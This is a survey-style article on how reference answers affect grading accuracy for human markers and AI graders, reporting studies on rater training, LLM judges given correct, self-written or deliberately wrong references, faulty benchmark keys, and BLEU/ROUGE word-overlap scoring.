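Research on job-performance ratings gives another reason for caution about standardisation. Trainers used to warn raters about common errors such as leniency (rating too generously) and halo (letting an overall impression affect every separate rating). Bernardin and Pence (1980) found that this training created new response habits and made ratings less accurate.

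*A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) discusses a likely explanation, which is that raters learn to give lower scores and to vary them more between categories, even though some people deserve high scores in every category. An essay marker with the same training might see excellent content and excellent style, worry about a halo effect, and lower one of the marks for no good reason.

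Pulakos randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither. The accuracy training familiarised raters with the rating scale and directed their attention to the behaviours they would evaluate. Everyone then rated videotaped performances for which Pulakos had established "true scores". Accuracy training made ratings more accurate. Error training reduced halo but did not affect accuracy, and people who received both were less accurate than those who received accuracy training alone.

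In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1979) had also found that training reduced halo without improving accuracy. So it seems fairly clear that training raters to avoid errors doesn't make them more accurate, but it's less certain whether it makes them less accurate.

Researchers later turned to frame-of-reference training, which gives raters a performance standard for each aspect they judge. According to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024), its ultimate goal is for raters to share a conception of performance. This training is closer to what exam boards do with rubrics and anchor papers. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training is an effective way to improve accuracy.

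*Rater training*, a study that separated the components of training, found that repeated practice improved accuracy and that feedback on the practice ratings increased the benefit. The instructional content made raters agree more with each other but did not make them more accurate than the control group. Critics fear that anchor papers have the same effect. However, the study appeared in a journal on personnel selection and did not concern exam marking.

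Even the favourable results assume that the experts who set the true scores did not themselves undervalue unusual performances.

### Can unusual anchors and senior markers solve the problem?

Defenders of standardised marking can reply that a careful exam board plans for unusual answers. It can show markers that more than one approach is acceptable by choosing anchor papers that reach the same score in different ways. It can also send hard cases to a senior marker. Haswell and Elliot describe a long-standing American system in which scorers train with anchor essays and a "table leader" may settle large disagreements. In the British exams covered by *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement*, team leaders re-marked a sample of each examiner's scripts. NAEP staff add scoring notes when a new type of response appears.

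This reply is plausible and probably answers the cruder versions of the charge. But a board can include only a few kinds of unusual answer, and the way anchors are chosen may make the most unusual ones less likely to be picked. Bouwer and colleagues, for example, used only letters on which their jurors had agreed closely.

Referral also fails when two markers undervalue an answer equally, because they don't disagree. Re-marking by a team leader doesn't depend on disagreement between markers, but it covers only a sample of scripts, and the team leader applies the same mark scheme as the examiner.

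The authority of senior markers can discourage dissent. In the Ofqual meetings, biology examiners were happy to explain why their marks differed from the principal examiner's. English examiners were often reluctant to admit to a different mark unless it was close to the one the principal examiner preferred. Morin and colleagues suggest that English relies more on a final authority because its questions and mark schemes leave so much to judgement. If they are right, examiners may be least willing to defend an unusual answer in the subjects where good answers vary most.

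## Does a reference answer help an AI grader when only one answer is right?

AI graders are easier to experiment on than human markers. A researcher can have the same model mark the same response with and without a reference answer, and the first marking won't influence the second. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports an early version of this experiment, using ten mathematics questions. GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, compared answers from two much weaker ones. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, making 20 comparisons. A comparison counted as a failure if GPT-4 marked an incorrect answer as correct.

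As a grader, GPT-4 failed 14 times out of 20 with the default prompt, 6 times when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 3 times when the prompt included a reference answer. GPT-4 can also misgrade a problem it is able to solve. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, it could solve an elementary problem when asked separately, but marked it wrongly because the answers in the prompt misled it.

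The fall from 14 to 3 is large, but with so few questions, the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance. The test also can't show whether the reference led GPT-4 to reject correct answers that looked different from it, because a grader that rejected every answer would have had no failures.

GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers that came with the benchmark. Krumdick and colleagues later checked the 40 answers to mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 were either wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. One gives the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0, but the correct area is 3.

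### What happened when five AI graders got different references

Krumdick and colleagues ran a much larger test. They had six models answer those 40 questions, with corrected references, and 160 finance questions like the one about the telephone lease. This produced 1,200 responses. Each received three human verdicts, and the researchers dropped the 14% that had no consensus or a consensus of "Not Sure". Five of the six models, all well behind the best models of late 2026, then served as graders.

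In the pairwise test, every pair contained one response the human labellers had marked correct and one they had marked incorrect. The prompt contained no reference answer, one written by the grader, or one written by a human. The labellers had also marked the graders' own answers, so the researchers could separate the questions each grader could answer from those it couldn't. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each grader and the human verdicts.

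| Grader | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Self-written reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
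| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

When GPT-4o graded answers to questions it could not answer itself, a human-written reference raised its kappa from 0.30 to 0.83. Using its own answer as the reference lowered kappa to 0.16, which makes sense because that answer was wrong. On questions it could answer, the human-written reference raised kappa by only 0.14.

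Single grading gave a similar result. On questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, its kappa was 0.16 with no reference, 0.13 with its own answer as the reference and 0.81 with a human-written one. Kappa was lower overall than in the pairwise test, probably because a pair with one right and one wrong response is easier to judge. Rewording the prompts made little difference.

Providing a good reference helped more than using a better grader. In single grading, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human-written references, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 without them.

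Krumdick and colleagues also tested whether it mattered that a human had written the reference. They took the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, so its answers could serve as verified machine-written references. As controls, they added "random" references, which belonged to other questions, and "wrong" references, which were human-written references edited to change the final answer while keeping the style. These results combine all five graders in single grading.

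| Reference | Kappa on all these questions | Kappa where the grader's own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The verified machine-written references did almost as well as the human ones, and the margins of error overlap. Random references had no clear effect overall, so the benefit seems to come from having the right answer rather than from having more text in the prompt or an example of good style.

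Wrong references made graders fail many correct responses, although GPT-4o sometimes overruled the reference. Kappa stayed above zero partly because wrong responses usually differed from the wrong reference too, so graders still correctly failed them.

### Why the gain is largest where the grader would have failed

A reference answer probably helps by supplying knowledge that the grader lacks. The grader only has to decide whether the response agrees with the reference, instead of first solving the problem itself. The reference helps less if the grader can already solve the problem.

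A reference can help even when the grader could have written it itself. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, using its own answer as the reference raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86. Writing an answer first may protect a grader from the mistake that Zheng and colleagues saw, in which a persuasive wrong response misleads a model that could have solved the problem.

Yi 1.5 34B is a partial exception to the pattern. In the pairwise test, it gained about as much from a human-written reference on questions it could answer (0.46) as on those it couldn't (0.43). It graded poorly without a reference even when it knew the answer, so it had more room to improve.

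Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, question whether graders mark some questions badly because they can't answer them. They had 11 models grade answers from three weaker ones. The graders did much better on questions they could answer themselves. But the weaker models were also right more often on those questions, and the graders tended to call answers correct. A grader that approves nearly every answer will look accurate on easy questions and inaccurate on hard ones, whether or not it can answer them itself.

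This objection is fair, but the effect still appears when Lin and colleagues report results separately for correct and incorrect answers. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.60 on wrong answers when it knew the right one and 0.31 when it didn't. All 11 graders scored higher when they knew the right answer, whether the answer they were grading was correct or incorrect. Krumdick and colleagues' pairwise test also avoids the problem, because every pair has one correct and one incorrect response, so a grader gains nothing by approving both.

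A human-written reference restores most of the lost agreement on questions that a grader can't answer. That would be surprising if these questions were harder to mark for other reasons, such as subtler errors in the responses.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found something similar when they varied whether graders could see the source document behind a claim. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims a grader catches and the share of sound ones it leaves alone, where 0.5 is chance. On one benchmark, the worst of three graders with the source (0.775) beat the best without it (0.587), although the most expensive grader cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Source documents probably help for the same reason reference answers do, which is that a more capable grader can't always work out a fact it hasn't seen.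 Kumar and colleagues also found that reference answers helped on questions with a single answer, but not on news summaries, which can be good in many different ways.

### Graders without a reference are often too generous

Lin and colleagues measured graders' tendency to approve too many answers by subtracting the percentage of answers that were correct from the percentage that each grader called correct. Averaged across their datasets, the excess ranged from 11 to 22 percentage points. It was 1 to 7 points on grade-school mathematics, which most of the graders could do almost perfectly, and 11 to 22 on MMLU Pro. These are net figures, so a grader that also rejected some correct answers must have accepted more wrong ones than its excess alone would indicate.

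Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found the same tendency in three languages. Adding reference answers to the prompt reversed as many as 85% of the graders' verdicts in the most extreme set-ups. They compared a subset with human annotations and found that the changes generally agreed with human judgement.

Graders can also be generous when they score on a scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 graders on responses to 5,000 prompts, many of which would not have had a single right answer. Scores bunched near the top of the scale, and the same grader often gave different scores on different runs. The researchers argue that this happens because most responses look strong when a grader sees them alone. A grader that doesn't know the right answer will see few faults in a fluent wrong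 one.

This could be a serious problem when developers train a model on its own verdicts, because such training assumes that the verdicts track whether answers are correct. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that this assumption fails when the grader has no reference answer.

### Do models favour their own answers?

A grader shows self-preference when it overrates its own responses. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 graded them than when humans did, and Claude-v1's won about 25% more often when Claude-v1 graded them. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers. The researchers thought the data too limited to establish a bias.

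Krumdick and colleagues measured how often each grader passed wrong responses. On average, graders did this more often with their own responses than with other models', whichever type of reference they had. The gap was particularly large when they had no reference or one they had written themselves. A human-written reference narrowed the gap and reduced errors of both kinds.

This can happen without favouritism. A model that gets a question wrong will often make the same mistake when it checks the answer. If its own answer is also the reference, the mistaken response will match the reference. A correct reference exposes the mistake regardless of its source.

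Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, did not observe significant self-preference among graders that had reference answers. The graders could also accurately judge responses to questions they had first answered wrongly, which fits this explanation.

### The human labellers had seen the reference too

The human verdicts in *No Free Labels* are a weak standard for detecting conformity. The labellers saw the same human-written reference as the AI graders, and Krumdick and colleagues instructed them to grade "only with respect to the reference answer", even if they thought it contained an error. They had to fail a response if either its final answer or its intermediate steps disagreed with the reference.

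In the lease example, the student who works out the rent by the month reaches the right figure through steps that aren't in the reference. A sensible labeller would probably pass this answer, since its steps don't contradict the reference. But a labeller who failed it could reasonably claim to be following the guidelines, and an AI grader that also failed it would get credit for agreeing with the labeller.

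Another finance question asks for the loan-to-value ratio of one class of securities. This ratio is usually the loan divided by the appraised value, which here gives about 33.3%. The reference answer is 34.5%, because it first subtracts a portion of the loan that the sponsor must retain. The question does mention the retained portion, so the question's author may have intended this calculation. Still, the labellers and any AI grader that followed the reference would mark a response wrong for using the ordinary definition.

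Krumdick and colleagues also left little room for divergent answers, because they wanted questions with unambiguous answers and excluded responses that labellers could not agree on. That was reasonable for a study of correctness, but it removed many of the cases in which conformity would show up.

The verified GPT-4o references provide a partial check on whether shared wording explains the agreement. The labellers had used the human-written reference, so graders given GPT-4o's version no longer shared a text with them. If shared wording had produced most of the agreement, kappa should have fallen close to its level without a reference. Kappa was 0.61 with GPT-4o's version, compared with 0.46 with no reference and 0.69 with the human-written one, so about two thirds of the gain remained. But labellers had verified GPT-4o's answers against the human references, so the two versions presumably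 had the same final answers and compatible steps.

Other studies have the same weakness. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, gave their human labellers reference answers and told them to mark a response correct if it meant the same as any of those answers.

### Tests on models from late 2026

In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) calculated the correct answers to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells from a database of 45,441 experimental devices, instead of using human labels. Some questions ask for a number from one paper, and others for a median or a trend across many papers. Six question-answering systems, all built on the model Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Three graders marked them, including Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger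 model than any in Krumdick and colleagues' study.

| Grader | Reference | Kappa with the calculated truth | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% |
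| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% |

The reference made all three graders less likely to accept wrong answers and less likely to reject correct ones. Without it, the two Qwen graders were so generous that both gave first place to the system that answered from memory, although only 4.2% of its answers were correct. Graders without a reference are often too generous, but Claude was mainly too severe, rejecting almost a third of the correct answers.

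Qwen3-14B was also grading its own answers, which might partly explain why it accepted wrong ones. But Qwen3-8B, which had written none of the answers, accepted even more of the wrong ones.

The 0.982 is less impressive than it looks, because Han and colleagues gave Claude the same calculated answer and tolerance rule (such as 5% for a median) that determined which responses counted as correct. Claude only had to read each response and compare it with that answer. Part of the gain from a reference on any single-answer question comes from this kind of matching, since a correct response repeats the reference.

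Even so, the responses were free text of two to five sentences, and Claude rejected only 2.3% of the correct ones, so it evidently did not need their wording to resemble the key's. But a response could still be marked wrong for following a different convention, for example on whether a record efficiency should include cells with several stacked layers. That response would also be wrong according to the calculated truth.

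Han and colleagues also re-graded 300 answers to measure reliability. The second verdict matched the first 97.3% of the time without a reference and 99.7% with one. Over the full set, Claude's accuracy was 84.9% without a reference and 99.4% with one. Without a reference, its verdicts were already highly repeatable, but about one in seven was wrong, so nearly all of the improvement was in accuracy. Supplying eight passages from the scientific literature instead of the reference raised kappa only from 0.557 to 0.576, because eight passages can't reveal the median of hundreds of devices.

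*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested 14 "decision models", which choose between fixed options without writing out any reasoning. On one benchmark, JudgeBench, which consists of pairs of responses to difficult questions, the models picked the better response 67% to 85% of the time without a reference. Subramanian then had GPT-5.6, a stronger model, write one short reference for each question, and asked the decision models whether each response's final answer agreed with it. Eleven of the 14 now scored between 90% and 93%, close to the 93% that GPT-5.6 scored when it reasoned about the pairs itself.

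The references also reduced a bias toward elaborate responses. On another benchmark, the accuracy of one model, Jev, fell by 12.9 points when the wrong response was the more elaborate one, but by only 0.1 points with a reference. Matching final answers leaves little room for style to influence the verdict, at least when a question has only one right answer.

Strong graders may gain little from a reference on questions they can solve. Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning and no reference, scored 94.7% on JudgeBench. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports low marking errors on structured physics questions, roughly 4% to 12% of the available marks, both with no solution and with a correct one. The solar-cell questions were different because even a very capable model could not know the answers without the database.

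A reference can also introduce errors when a question seems to have one answer but the reference omits some correct responses. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports a check of 624 answers to factual questions. Graders who relied on references wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. A match with the reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

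## What does an AI grader do when the reference answer is wrong?

When the reference answer is wrong, a grader that only compares responses with it will reject correct responses and accept any that repeat the reference's mistake. A grader that works out the answer for itself will do the opposite, provided it gets the answer right. When the reference is right, the two graders should usually reach the same verdicts, which makes them hard to tell apart.

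Whether a grader should follow or overrule the reference depends on the task. If the task is to check for a match, the grader should follow the reference even when it seems wrong, because the facts may have changed since the grader's training or the test's author may have used fictional facts on purpose. If the task is to find out whether a response is true, the grader should overrule a wrong reference so that a student doesn't lose marks for a mistake in the answer key.

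*Locomo-Plus* (2026) describes a case in which an AI grader was right to overrule the reference answer. The reference answer dated an event to "The Sunday before 25 May 2023", but in the conversation the question was about, the event fell on a Saturday. Two human markers followed the reference and failed a response that said Saturday. The AI grader passed the response and pointed out the inconsistency.

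Sometimes it is less clear whether the grader should judge if a response is correct or if it matches the reference. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports one error among 30 AI grader verdicts that researchers checked. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the response explained that the two characters have no names. The reference was based on a different reading of the question, but the grader accepted the response. The researchers counted this as an error because the grader was supposed to compare each response with a single reference, although they admitted that the response was hard to fault.

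### The swapped-reference experiment

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, treated grading as a matching task. They took about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, and 452 from FreshQA. SciQ covers science, and the other datasets are mostly general knowledge. For each question, they swapped the reference for a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They also had a model write one response that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the swapped one, and they checked the results by hand.

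Two references and two responses make four combinations. For example, one question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, the tiger, and the swapped one is Bing Russell, an American actor. The percentages below are for all the NQ-Open questions with random swaps.

| Reference | Response | Verdict that counts as right | GPT-4o gave this verdict | GPT-5 gave this verdict |
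|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct | 94.5% | 99.7% |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect | 98.5% | 97.1% |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect | 91.7% | 92.6% |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct | 26.8% | 98.7% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.5% with the original references to about 59% with the swapped ones. With swapped references, a grader that always followed the reference would score 100%, one that relied entirely on its own (correct) knowledge would score 0%, and one that rejected every answer would score 50%. GPT-4o was closest to the grader that rejects everything, since it usually rejected both true answers that did not match the reference, such as "Shere Khan", and false answers that did, such as "Bing Russell".

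Lee and colleagues attribute the fall to graders' over-reliance on their own knowledge. This explains why GPT-4o rejected the false answers, but not why it rejected the true ones. GPT-4o seems to have accepted a response only if it was true and matched the reference answer.

The 13 graders were three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. This table shows how many percentage points seven of the 13 lost when the reference changed.

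| Grader | NQ-Open, random swap | NQ-Open, plausible swap | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 11.0 | 41.1 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 3.5 | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 24.2 | 5.3 | 57.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 28.9 | 5.8 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 2.1 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

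Lee and colleagues made random swaps by taking an answer from another question, and plausible swaps by asking GPT-5 for a believable mistake. For a question about who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, the right answer is Gianluigi Buffon, the plausible swap is Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, and the random swap is Joyce John II, who wasn't a footballer. Mistakes in real answer keys are probably more like the plausible swaps, so results from the random swaps are likely to overstate how often graders overrule a faulty key.

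Larger models were not consistently better at following the reference. GPT-5 followed it almost every time, and the reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B did much better than the ordinary version. But a smaller reasoning model, Qwen 3 4B, lost 40 points on SciQ with random swaps, and it failed in a different way from GPT-4o. It accepted 92.7% of false responses that matched the reference but rejected only 24.0% of true responses that contradicted it, so it seems to have passed responses that were either true or matched the reference.

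### Did the graders fall back on what they already knew?

Lee and colleagues found questions on which a grader's own answer differed from the original reference, and replaced the reference with the grader's answer. For example, GPT-4o's word for the separation of church and state was "secularism", while the original reference was "separationism". With these swaps, the graders lost almost no accuracy, so they could follow an unusual reference when they agreed with it.

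Graders also lost more accuracy when they were likely to have more information about the subject. The loss was larger when the swapped reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. A grader presumably has enough information about Dwayne Johnson to rule him out as the actor who played the Elephant Man. The loss was small for facts that change quickly and larger for facts that never change.

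Lee and colleagues also read GPT-4o's reasoning in 50 cases where it had given the right verdict with the standard prompt but the wrong one when asked to reason first. In every case, it had relied on its own knowledge instead of the reference. For the Mowgli question, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan.

This is good evidence that prior knowledge matters, but disagreement alone doesn't seem to make a grader overrule a reference. In the "secularism" test, the original reference contradicted the grader's own answer, yet graders did about equally well with either reference. Graders may overrule a reference mainly when they are confident or when the reference looks absurd.

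### Prompts that did not solve the problem

Lee and colleagues tried four other prompts with GPT-4o. In one, they told it to ignore outside knowledge and use only the reference. In another, they included scored examples in which the right verdict was based on a swapped reference. In the third, they asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in the last, they took a majority vote over several such attempts. The table shows how many points of accuracy GPT-4o lost with each.

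| Prompt | NQ-Open, random swap | NQ-Open, plausible swap | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Use only the reference | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Scored examples | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Reasoning with a majority vote | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The direct instruction helped on every dataset, but much of the problem remained. Scored examples made little difference or made things slightly worse. Step-by-step reasoning helped with plausible swaps but, in these two datasets, hurt with random ones. With random swaps on SciQ, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to well below 50%, so GPT-4o was no longer simply rejecting everything and must have accepted many true responses that contradicted the reference. These count as errors when the task is to match the reference,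 but a teacher with a faulty answer key would want those responses accepted.

### When wrong references make graders reject correct answers

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* reports a seemingly opposite result. Five graders marked GPT-3.5's responses to 1,151 physics questions from textbooks and British school exams, most of them worth one or two marks. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 corrupt each official solution, for example by doubling the main number, flipping a sign or introducing a factor of ten. They then measured how far each grader's marks were from those of human markers, as a percentage of the marks available.

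| Grader | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 36.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2% | 10.1% | 38.4% |

Every grader did worse with a false solution than with none. On the 652 responses that human markers had given full marks, the graders' average error with a false solution was about 29% to 60% of the marks. All five graders gave zero to five of these responses, each to a question worth several marks.

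The graders still ranked responses fairly well when given a false solution. The rank correlation between Claude's marks and the human marks was 0.82 without a solution and 0.72 with a false one. This is possible because wrong responses still got low marks and some right ones still got credit. A false solution would do more damage in an exam with a fixed pass mark.

Krumdick and colleagues had also found earlier that graders rejected correct responses when the reference was wrong. Lin and colleagues saw the same effect when the reference was the grader's own wrong answer.

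These findings conflict with the swapped-reference experiment less than they seem to. The important case in the physics experiment is a true response marked against a wrong reference, like "Shere Khan" marked against "Bing Russell". GPT-4o and GPT-5 also rejected more than 90% of such responses on NQ-Open. Lee and colleagues counted those rejections as successes because they wanted graders to follow the reference, while the physics researchers counted them as errors. GPT-4o failed mainly on false responses that matched a false reference. The physics experiment would have had few of those, since GPT-3.5 would rarely have made the exact mistake that DeepSeek introduced.

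When Qwen 2.5 72B was given a random wrong reference on SciQ, it rejected only 23.1% of true responses, so it often overruled the reference. The physics graders may have deferred more because their references were harder to check. A grader can recognise without calculating that Bing Russell is not Mowgli's enemy, but it has to do the calculation to detect a doubled force. The physics prompt asked for a mark with no written reasoning, so the graders had little opportunity to calculate.

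The instructions may also have mattered. The physics graders had to mark strictly against the solution but also credit any clearly correct alternative method. Krumdick and colleagues went further and told graders that the reference "is always correct". The physics graders were also newer than most of those in the swapped-reference experiment, where the newest GPT model followed the reference most closely. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it's unclear which matters most. If newer graders do follow references more closely, mistakes in the references will do more harm.

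### How common are faulty references?

Wrong reference answers are common in some widely used tests. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that developers use to compare models. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The auditors revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some questions only needed a better explanation or clearer wording, and about half of the 1,832 that did not pass had valid reference answers. The other 900 or so had reference answers that were wrong or that the auditors could not verify.

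GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on text-only questions whose wording or answer the auditors had revised. Some of this gain came from clearer questions, but graders using the original key must also have failed many correct responses.

A reference can also be faulty because it allows only one of several acceptable answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) dropped 11 of 90 physics questions from the same exam during labelling. One question about metal fatigue requires assuming a maximum number of loading cycles. The reference assumes 10 million, but 1 million is equally standard and gives a different answer.

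Other tests vary widely in how many errors they contain. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports two wrong keys in a 28-question high-school statistics exam and none in two more advanced exams. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) examined models' apparent errors on older benchmarks and found that bad questions or labels caused 0% to 93% of them, depending on the benchmark, and more than half on most benchmarks.

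Even if few keys are wrong, they can cause a large share of the failures a grader reports, and that share grows as the model being graded improves. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 keys are wrong, that the grader always follows the key, and that the model's mistakes are spread evenly across the questions and never match a wrong key. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly will be marked wrong on 430 of them, including 30 that it answered correctly. A model that answers 98% correctly will be marked wrong on 69, including 49 that it answered correctly.

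### When should a grader overrule the reference?

Overruling the reference whenever the grader disagrees with it would be risky. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, flagged questions on which at least half the models agreed on an answer other than the official one. Another model then checked these questions against authoritative sources. The official answer was wrong in 238 cases and right in 653, with most of the rest uncertain, so always siding with the models would have replaced more right answers than wrong ones.

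Always following the reference causes grading errors too. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 81 + 4 = 85, which is 5 × 17. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers every solution. The grader, GPT-5 mini, failed this response because its instructions were to treat the reference as correct.

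An older grader, Omni-Judge, accepted it, but that may have been luck. Experts reviewed 100 of Omni-Judge's disagreements with GPT-5 mini and, excluding those with faulty questions, found Omni-Judge at fault in 96.4%. Eleven of the 100 involved a wrong or incomplete reference answer.

A grader can do better if it has evidence other than the reference and its own memory. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* describes 26 responses that were labeled wrong based on the references but that human annotators judged factually correct. Graders given only the references scored these responses between 0.29 and 0.34 on average, while graders given relevant facts retrieved from other sources scored them between 0.65 and 0.78.

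## Does a reference answer help when many different answers are good?

Reference answers help so much with factual questions because a correct response has to agree with a correct reference. But a translation, summary or piece of advice can differ from a good reference and be just as good. Researchers compared such texts with references long before AI graders existed, using programs that counted shared words.

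### Scoring by word overlap

BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues published in 2002, became the most common automatic measure of machine translation. It scores a translation by its overlap with one or more reference translations. *BLEUBERI* (2025), which revisits the metric, gives the formula:

BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of the translation's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, for n from 1 to 4, and wₙ is the weight on each length. With equal weights, the formula takes the geometric mean of the four shares. A repeated word counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. BP penalizes translations shorter than the reference.

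*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) applies a similar method to summaries. It counts the words, word sequences and word pairs that a summary shares with "ideal" summaries written by humans. It mainly measures how much of the reference the summary covers, while BLEU measures how much of the translation appears in the reference.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the reference is "The council closed the old bridge after the storm". One candidate changes only "after" to "before", and another is accurate but uses different words. To keep the arithmetic short, the score uses only single words and two-word sequences, so it is √(p₁ × p₂). All three sentences have nine words, so there is no brevity penalty.

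| Candidate | Single words shared | Two-word sequences shared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council closed the old bridge before the storm | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 0.82 |
| When the storm ended councillors shut the ageing bridge | 4 of 9 | 1 of 8 | 0.24 |

The wrong sentence scores more than three times as high as the correct paraphrase. Standard BLEU, which counts sequences of up to four words, would give the wrong sentence 0.66 and the paraphrase 0, because the paraphrase shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Developers usually calculate BLEU over a whole test set, where a few odd sentences matter less, but a consistent difference in style between a system's output and the references still affects the overall score.

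### A good translation can be a bad yardstick

Human translators tend to keep the word order and sentence structure of the original, which produces a style called translationese. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, suspected that references in this style favour machine translations in the same style. They paid linguists to paraphrase the reference translations from a 2019 English-to-German competition as much as possible without changing the meaning. For the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle", the standard reference follows the English order, while one paraphrase begins with the churches' problems and ends with the silent bells.

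Freitag and colleagues then scored three systems with both kinds of reference. They had trained the first only on pairs of English and German sentences. The other two also learned from German text without an English original, which usually makes translations sound more natural. Human raters scored each system from 0 to 100 for how well it conveyed the meaning of the English.

| System | Human rating | BLEU, standard reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
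|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic editing to sound more natural | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With extra German text in training | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

BLEU ranked the worst system first with standard references but put all three systems in the right order with paraphrased ones, although their scores were very close. The results for all 22 systems in the competition are better evidence. Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Switching to paraphrased references raised the tau between BLEU's ranking and the human ranking from 0.72 to 0.79, and from 0.75 to 0.91 for the 2018 competition.

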